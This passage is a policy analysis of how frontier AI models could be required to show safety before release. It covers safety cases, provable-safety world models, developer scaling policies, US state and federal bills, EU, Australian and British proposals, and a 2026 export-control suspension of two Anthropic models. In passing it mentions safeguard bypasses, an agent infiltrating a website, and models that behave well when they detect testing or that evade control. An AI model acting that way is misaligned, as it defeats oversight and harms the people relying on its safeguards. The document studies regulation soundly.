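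A proof can hold in the world model and still fail in the real world. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps, the chance that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, this guarantees a probability of about 99 per cent over 10,000 steps but only 37 per cent over a million. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit.

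The specification is a more serious problem because there is no agreed definition of harm to use in a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. In the biological weapon example, a rule against any answer that could help a weapon-maker would also prohibit much ordinary microbiology teaching. A rule against naming certain pathogens would be easier to verify, but a user could get around it by describing them. A measurable substitute for harm can also stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

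They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that better AI could help people write one. Their method looks more practical for narrower devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Such a synthesiser could block one way of using a chatbot's advice, though it would not make the advice itself harmless. A regulator could give that barrier real weight because a clever prompt to the chatbot would not defeat it.

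### The criticism from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for borrowing the idea of a safety case without most of the engineering practice behind it. In industries such as aviation, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not find dangerous behaviour. The paper contrasts this with aerospace engineering, where safety comes from decisions made throughout development and testing is only part of the evidence.

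On this view, the safety case for the hypothetical model starts too late. An engineer would first try to remove a hazard, then reduce the remaining risk and record who accepted whatever was left. In Feakins and colleagues' example, dangerous knowledge comes from the training data, but the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds another safeguard because refusals are imperfect. Decisions before training can also affect later safeguards. For example, a new design may perform better but make the model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

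The criticism is partly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend building the case during development and updating it after release. But their sample argument is mainly about whether a trained model has crossed capability limits, which fits the pattern Feakins and colleagues describe. Feakins and colleagues also object to an earlier proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. That objection would also apply to Buhl and colleagues' suggestion of gradually replacing safety cases with rules, but it is less convincing there, since a regulator might sensibly use fixed rules for familiar dangers and keep safety cases for new ones.

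Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards to include. If a developer considers only events that kill thousands of people or cost billions, it may overlook the psychological harm a model could cause by flattering users. They warn that a poorly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve what people have already decided to do. The Nimrod review found much the same fault.

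They recommend the British duty to reduce the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. They think this duty eases the problem that human extinction might count as an infinite loss. That seems doubtful, because no precaution would be grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of extinction would rule out release.

### Where a gate can stand

Deployment can have several gates, where a developer or regulator decides whether a model may go further. The claim about biological weapons would need different support at each gate.

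| Gate | What refusal can still prevent | What the biological safety case would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The creation of a dangerous model | Forecasts of its abilities, and a choice of training data, because there is no finished model to test |
| Internal use | Misuse by staff, and harm from the model acting inside the company | Supervision, and security against theft |
| Limited release | Access beyond a known group | Checks on users, and a way to withdraw access quickly |
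| General release | Access by anonymous and persistent attackers | Strong evidence for both the inability and control arguments |
| Open weights | Copies that the developer can't recall | An inability argument that holds without any safeguards |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. Users of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't close their accounts. The control argument fails, so the claim depends entirely on the model adding little to what a novice could learn elsewhere. A regulator could reasonably approve the hypothetical model for monitored use but refuse to let the developer publish its weights. Because publication is irreversible, the case for waiting is also much stronger if better evidence is coming.

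In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered separate licences for developing a model and for deploying it widely. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI, where other kinds of regulation seemed inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the models of the time. A deployment licence might come too late, because someone could steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally or test them with outside workers first. A company might also never release a model and instead sell products that the model helped to invent.

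Anderljung and colleagues found American precedents for controlling dangerous work during development. Experimental aircraft need special certification before testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government. They also warned that badly designed licensing could burden safety research and favour established companies.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a detailed procedure based on American aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training any model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would forecast the model's abilities at several stages of training, and the regulator could pause the work if the results far exceeded the forecasts. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments before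 release and have further duties afterwards.

Aircraft requirements can be specific. Emergency lights must provide the required illumination for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions in addition to the standard rules. *Certified Safe* recommends that AI requirements also be specific and testable, and that meeting all of them be enough to justify release. This approach, near-full compliance, suits aircraft because regulators have had decades to learn what to require. *Certified Safe* doesn't propose a list of requirements for AI, and it identifies the difficulty of writing one as one of the main obstacles to this approach.

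The forecasts may be more useful until there is an agreed, complete list of safety requirements, because a regulator could require accurate forecasts without one. If a model repeatedly turns out to be more capable than its developer predicted, the regulator has reason to doubt the developer's other claims about it. But accurate forecasts would show only that the developer understood the model's abilities, not that the model was safe.

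*Certified Safe* also admits that a company could secretly use a model internally before approval. To enforce an approval requirement for internal use, inspectors would need to see what was happening inside the company, whereas anyone can see a public release. The computing threshold could also miss a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently, and it may cover some harmless models.

### The developers' own gates

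AI companies have written their own conditions for training and releasing models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made an early comparison of three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. The policies generally called for tests during training, before deployment and after release. Plans for outside oversight were less settled, and the companies mainly said they intended to explore it.

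Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". A company that writes its own measures, as Anthropic did, can sincerely follow its policy and still accept more risk than the public would, even if the commitment sounds like demonstrated safety.

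Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is organised around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. It also provides for external review and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A Risk Report could serve some of the purposes of a safety case if it explained why the evidence justified a decision and what evidence would have changed that decision.

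People who followed the policy disagreed about the change. GovAI, the research centre where Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper, argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it would not follow. Whether the change did any good would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. The blogger Zvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

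GovAI has a point, because a regulator learns little from a promise that a company won't keep. But as Zvi's complaint shows, a public commitment was supposed to be something that employees, customers and governments could rely on. They could rely on Anthropic's earlier policy only if the company would follow it even when that became difficult. If a company can revise a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, outsiders should give the next one less weight, however candidly the company explains the revision.

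Anthropic strengthened outside review in April 2026 by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the provisions for selecting reviewers and giving them access. Reviewers can find errors that the company missed, but unlike a regulator, they cannot refuse a licence.

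The same month that it gave the trust these powers, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals in its roadmap by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. This work is useful, but a regulator could learn very little from it about whether a particular model was safe to release.

OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In May it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements. The governance framework applies OpenAI's process for assessing and reducing risk to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use in only some cases, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. Its check on internal use is therefore narrower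 than the one Anderljung and colleagues had in mind when they warned that a model could have a significant impact before its release.

GovAI counts eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023. These frameworks can make companies test their models more carefully, but the company that wants to release the model also writes the standard. A reactor operator must ask the NRC to change a licence condition it finds too strict, whereas Anthropic could replace its commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

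## Which standards have lawmakers written or proposed for frontier AI?

In 2024 a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, applied the phrase "reasonable assurance" to AI. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol that, if followed, would provide reasonable assurance against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

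SB 1047 specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The bill tolerated any risk that was not unreasonable and required an unspecified level of confidence short of certainty. The NRC's wording is about as loose, but its staff review each application and its commissioners make a finding. Under SB 1047, developers would have certified their own compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and no official would have had to make a finding before release.

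Opponents said the bill demanded proof of safety that nobody could supply, although its definition of reasonable assurance plainly did not require proof. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that August that no developer could predict every possible use of a model. Because developers had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury and the bill didn't specify how much uncertainty was acceptable, a cautious company lawyer might have read it much as the opponents did.

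### From assurance to care

On 15 August 2024 Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways, that developers can't foresee every harm, and that reasonable care was already the most common standard in liability law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would consider factors such as the quality of its safety protocol and how well it had investigated the risks.

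Suppose a developer runs the trial with 100 volunteers in each group, and the result is too imprecise to show whether its model helps novices make a biological weapon. The developer would struggle to claim reasonable assurance. Under a reasonable care standard, it could argue that a prudent company would have run the same trial. A critic could answer that a prudent company would have waited for a larger one. The amended bill also still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But the dispute would now be more about the developer's conduct than about what the evidence showed.

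Developers originally had to specify their tests before training, but under the amendments they only had to record them before deployment. Calvin explained that testing is often iterative and a developer may not know in advance which tests it will need. That is a fair point about research, but the change removed one of the few duties that applied before a dangerous model existed.

The changes to enforcement probably mattered more than the change of standard. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped its tests would owe none if neither resulted. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division. Courts could still issue injunctions, but the bill no longer named shutting down or deleting a model as a remedy. Anthropic had asked in July for a move away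 from enforcement before harm occurs, and it got much of what it wanted.

The burden of proof shifted less than the new wording suggests, because the state's attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court under either version. The attorney general could have done so under the earlier version by showing that the developer's protocol did not support the required confidence, but under the later one had to show carelessness and usually had to wait for harm or an imminent threat.

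Some amendments weakened the bill, but others made it stricter. Developers had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and the state would write binding rules for auditors instead of only guidance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener had already dropped the reasonable assurance standard and most early enforcement, but neither change addressed the governor's objection.

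### The laws that passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and imposes no general duty of assurance or care. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

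New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of federal legislation from Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes Illinois' SB 315 as a closely related frontier-safety statute.

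A company can comply with the California law by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The company must describe its risk thresholds, but the law does not limit how high they can be. Publishing the framework is still somewhat useful because employees, journalists and rival companies can compare it with what the company does, and the state has definite commitments to enforce. But the law does not have a regulator assess whether a model is safe enough to release.

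The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, are acceptable. It must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, justify them, and leave a safety margin for errors in its evaluations. It then reports its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office.

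The code is closer to demonstrated safety than the American laws are, because it requires the company to reach a conclusion about safety before release. But the company writes and applies the criteria itself. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, although the AI Act allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model later.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 House bill by Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its central standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both.

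A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide help with certain weapons that isn't publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

The definition closely resembles the break-even rule for approving a system that may be dangerous, and it has the same weakness when the loss is very large. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If we compare averages, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent a year. By comparison, the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allowed a chance of 1 in 10 million.

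If the chance were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year and the model would pass easily. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance would prevent $5 billion of that loss, fifty times its cost. The developer could still leave it out because the benefits already outweigh the risk, but the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would require it.

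Nuclear law is also stricter because its adequate protection standard does not depend on cost or loosen for a very useful reactor. The FRONTIER Act could allow a more useful model to pose more risk. Unlike patients who receive a new heart valve, people killed by a weapon that a model helped to build may never have benefited from the model.

There is a reasonable case for counting benefits, since a frontier model might speed up the discovery of medicines or find weaknesses in hospital computers before criminals do, and a standard that ignored this could lead to deaths. The definition also lets verifiers give extra weight to losses from which society would not recover, rather than just multiplying probabilities by dollars. But the bill does not tell them to do so, or specify how sure they must be about the risks or the benefits. Developers know the most about the benefits they anticipate and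 have good reason to be optimistic about them.

### Licences for the verifiers

The bill assigns the comparison to independent verification organisations. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one. These are developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. To get a licence, an applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level.

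The bill creates a licensing system, but the models themselves need no licence. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops or operates a frontier model, and it also pays a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's address, owners and contacts.

The verifier would send the government and the developer a report at least every six months. It would cover internal use of models as well as released ones, which answers the concern that Anderljung and colleagues had about checks that apply only at release. After each report:

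1. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it has responded, or will respond, to the recommended corrections.
2. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. The developer sends that opinion to the government within 30 days of receiving the report.

None of these steps has to happen before a release. The bill doesn't directly order developers to make the corrections, although Commerce would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

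A separate yearly audit would check whether each large developer had followed its own framework. This is close to what accountants mean by reasonable assurance. The bill is right to separate the audit from the verifier's job, which is harder because the verifier must judge whether the framework is good enough.

Developers would choose their verifiers, so a verifier might be lenient to win business. The bill tries to counter this by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. But the bill weakens that incentive by protecting licensed verifiers, even careless ones, from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

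The system would also take time to start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first verifier that December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of 2029.

### The Secretary's emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if there was no time.

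From then on, the government has to justify the suspension, and the model goes back into use if the evidence remains unclear. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so a developer that requests a hearing on the tenth day could get its decision on the fortieth, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

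Courts would be more deferential than these deadlines suggest. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a company might be wrongly shut down for six weeks. A judge could then set aside the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is roughly how courts have treated the NRC's technical judgements. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

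The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, which can be present today even if the disaster is years away. Read literally, the bill could let the Secretary act against almost any serious risk, though a developer would surely argue that the word "imminent" must narrow that power.

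The outcome of the dispute would determine what happens to a model that fails the verifier's test without any sign of an approaching disaster. If the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, the expected loss would be $100 billion, twice the benefit. The Secretary could suspend the model under the literal reading. Under the narrower one, the verifier would report the deficiency and the developer would describe its plans, but the model could stay in use.

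An order would also do little about published weights. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so it would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded the model and was running it independently.

Along with creating the emergency power and the verifiers, the proposal would limit other authorities. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. The federal government, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure, a limit directly relevant to the White House's informal agreements with developers.

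### Two other drafts in Washington

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers. The duty would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

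Senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would let an official examine a company's precautions before anyone was hurt. But evidence of reasonable steps would not establish that the company's technology was safe, as the dispute over Shoreham's evacuation plan showed.

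On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation of models before companies deployed them, internally or to the public. They also asked Congress to let states adopt stricter rules.

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had privately offered lawmakers its own draft bill. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review each covered developer and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack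 or a model that evaded its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses similar thresholds but also covers chemical and nuclear weapons.

The larger difference is whether a judge must agree before a model is suspended. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model at once and defend the decision afterwards. If the evidence took three weeks to assemble, the model would stay in use during that time under Anthropic's draft but be suspended under the FRONTIER Act.

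Requiring a judge's approval helps protect companies from a Secretary who might suspend a model for political reasons, and even a short suspension could drive away customers. But a judge has no technical staff, and the draft seems poorly suited to a danger that grows by the hour. Letting the Secretary suspend a model for a few days, followed by prompt court review, would address both problems better than either bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be one of the companies the law restrained.

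### Proposals in Australia and Britain

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties:

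- Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- Identify and manage serious risks
- Allow independent evaluation of models
- Notify the government rapidly of incidents
- Publish a safety and security framework
- Respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". The list does not include a requirement for approval before release or an explicit power to stop a release. The government did not publish a draft law or a starting date, and it has not yet defined what counts as a serious risk. As announced, the plan resembles the American state laws but adds compulsory evaluation.

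A British parliamentary committee went much further a week later, on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds, safety evidence before release, powers to halt deployment, and stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed. Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to regulate and tests models only with the developers' voluntary cooperation.

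Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports evidence that developers use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk society should accept, the Institute to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the result. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services already in use.

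This division of labour is the best feature of any of the proposals. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. If ministers had to publish a limit, developers would know what they had to show, and voters would know who was responsible for it. The committee's summary leaves open how confident the regulator must be that a model's risk is below the limit, so it does not yet settle the choice between reasonable assurance and demonstrated safety.

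The committee can only recommend a bill, and the government has not committed to these powers. In September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed four safeguards, none of which is a licence: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

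### What happens if the regulator does nothing

One American bill would establish full licensing for powerful AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks and create a federal department to set safety requirements and inspect powerful models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need the department's approval before deploying these models.

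| Text | Who judges the risk | When | What the developer must show | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | By release | That it published a framework and follows it | Nobody, under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | By release | Much the same as in California | Nobody, under this law |
| EU code of practice | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Before release and afterwards | That systemic risks are acceptable by its own criteria | The Commission, under the AI Act |
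| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier, for the largest developers | At least every six months | That benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Unsettled | Possibly before release | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | A registered evaluator | Periodically | Test results and a safety plan | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
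| Australian plan | The developer and independent evaluators | Unsettled | That it identifies and manages serious risks | Unsettled |
| British committee's proposal | A new regulator, within limits set by ministers | Before high-risk deployment | An independently scrutinised safety assessment | The regulator |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | Before deployment | That the model meets the department's requirements | The department, by withholding approval |

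A duty to show safety differs most clearly from a power to intervene when the regulator does nothing. A model that needs a licence stays unreleased, while one subject only to a power to intervene goes on sale. If developers finish 15 frontier models in a year and officials have time to examine ten, a licensing system delays the other five, which may be safe, while a power to intervene lets them be released without any government examination.

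An official needs evidence of danger to use an emergency power, and there may be very little before release, especially if a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. That lack of evidence would protect the model from an emergency order, but would keep it off the market under demonstrated safety. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers reduce the problem by gathering evidence continuously, but a model can be released before they finish.

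A power to intervene is still worth having alongside a licence, because any test before release will miss some dangers. The NRC, for example, can shut down a reactor it has already licensed. An emergency power is also much less burdensome when most models are harmless, because officials step in only occasionally. It is weakest for models with open weights. The British committee's proposal is the only one in the table that combines evidence before release, a power to stop and specific attention to irreversible releases.

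As of December 2026, none of the federal proposals was law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and hoped for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in November. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

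Democrats will then control both houses, though President Trump could veto what they pass. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that members of Congress had not agreed on the core of a law or on whether it should override state rules. Wiener, who will be among the new members, has proposed independently verified safety standards with fines for violations.

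Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Those changes would give the government more information about dangerous models, but none would require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

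## What happened when Washington made a model's release depend on its approval?

None of these bills was law in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its power over exports to require its permission for access to two Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model. Fable 5, released earlier that month, was a public version with extra safeguards, partly to stop people from using it to break into computers. Commerce controlled access to the models for 18 days, in effect acting as a licensing agency.

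### Three letters

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invited developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The order seemed to rule out licensing, stating that nothing in the section containing this invitation authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, which included Commerce's export controls.

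At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a private letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had done so by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

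Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the company had told the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had money to lose by reporting the problem, which makes its report more credible. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He described the weakness as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

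Anthropic considered the finding minor. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few simple, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It added that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a method that defeated them across the board.

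The public learned the government's stated reason from the press. On 15 June Reuters reported that Lutnick had cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order.

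Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards. Restricting access to a short list of known users limits the damage if a safeguard fails, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

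A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the method Amazon had reported. It began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Judging the episode as a licence

Lutnick cited two legal powers. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, one lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of its product reaching certain foreign military-intelligence users. Commerce has sent private letters of this kind fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

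Export law probably doesn't cover access to Fable 5. Users never receive the model. They send text to a computer that Anthropic controls and get text back. Commerce had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought Commerce lacked the power. The government would probably reply that a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is strained, because existing rules don't treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as an export.

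The legal test was also a poor match for the danger. The order left American citizens free to use the models, although a safeguard that fails for a Russian intelligence officer also fails for an American criminal. Even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, any American user could still have exploited the weakness. The order also restricted a French hospital as tightly as the Chinese military.

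"Unacceptable risk" is as vague as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "undue risk", but the Commission also has detailed requirements that objectors can dispute. Commerce had published no such requirements for a model's safeguards. The second letter's test of "appropriate safeguards" was no more specific about what the safeguards had to prevent or how reliably. When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), but he did not say what test the model had passed.

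Anthropic had the burden of proof while the requirement lasted, because its models stayed off unless Commerce acted. Before 12 June, the reverse was true. A regulator can reasonably shift the burden when it learns of a serious danger, but Anthropic had to answer an accusation whose details it had mostly heard by word of mouth. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure would at least have required the Secretary to present adequate evidence at a hearing.

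The government did not publish its order, reasons or legal basis, so outsiders couldn't compare Amazon's finding with Anthropic's reply or check what had improved by 30 June.

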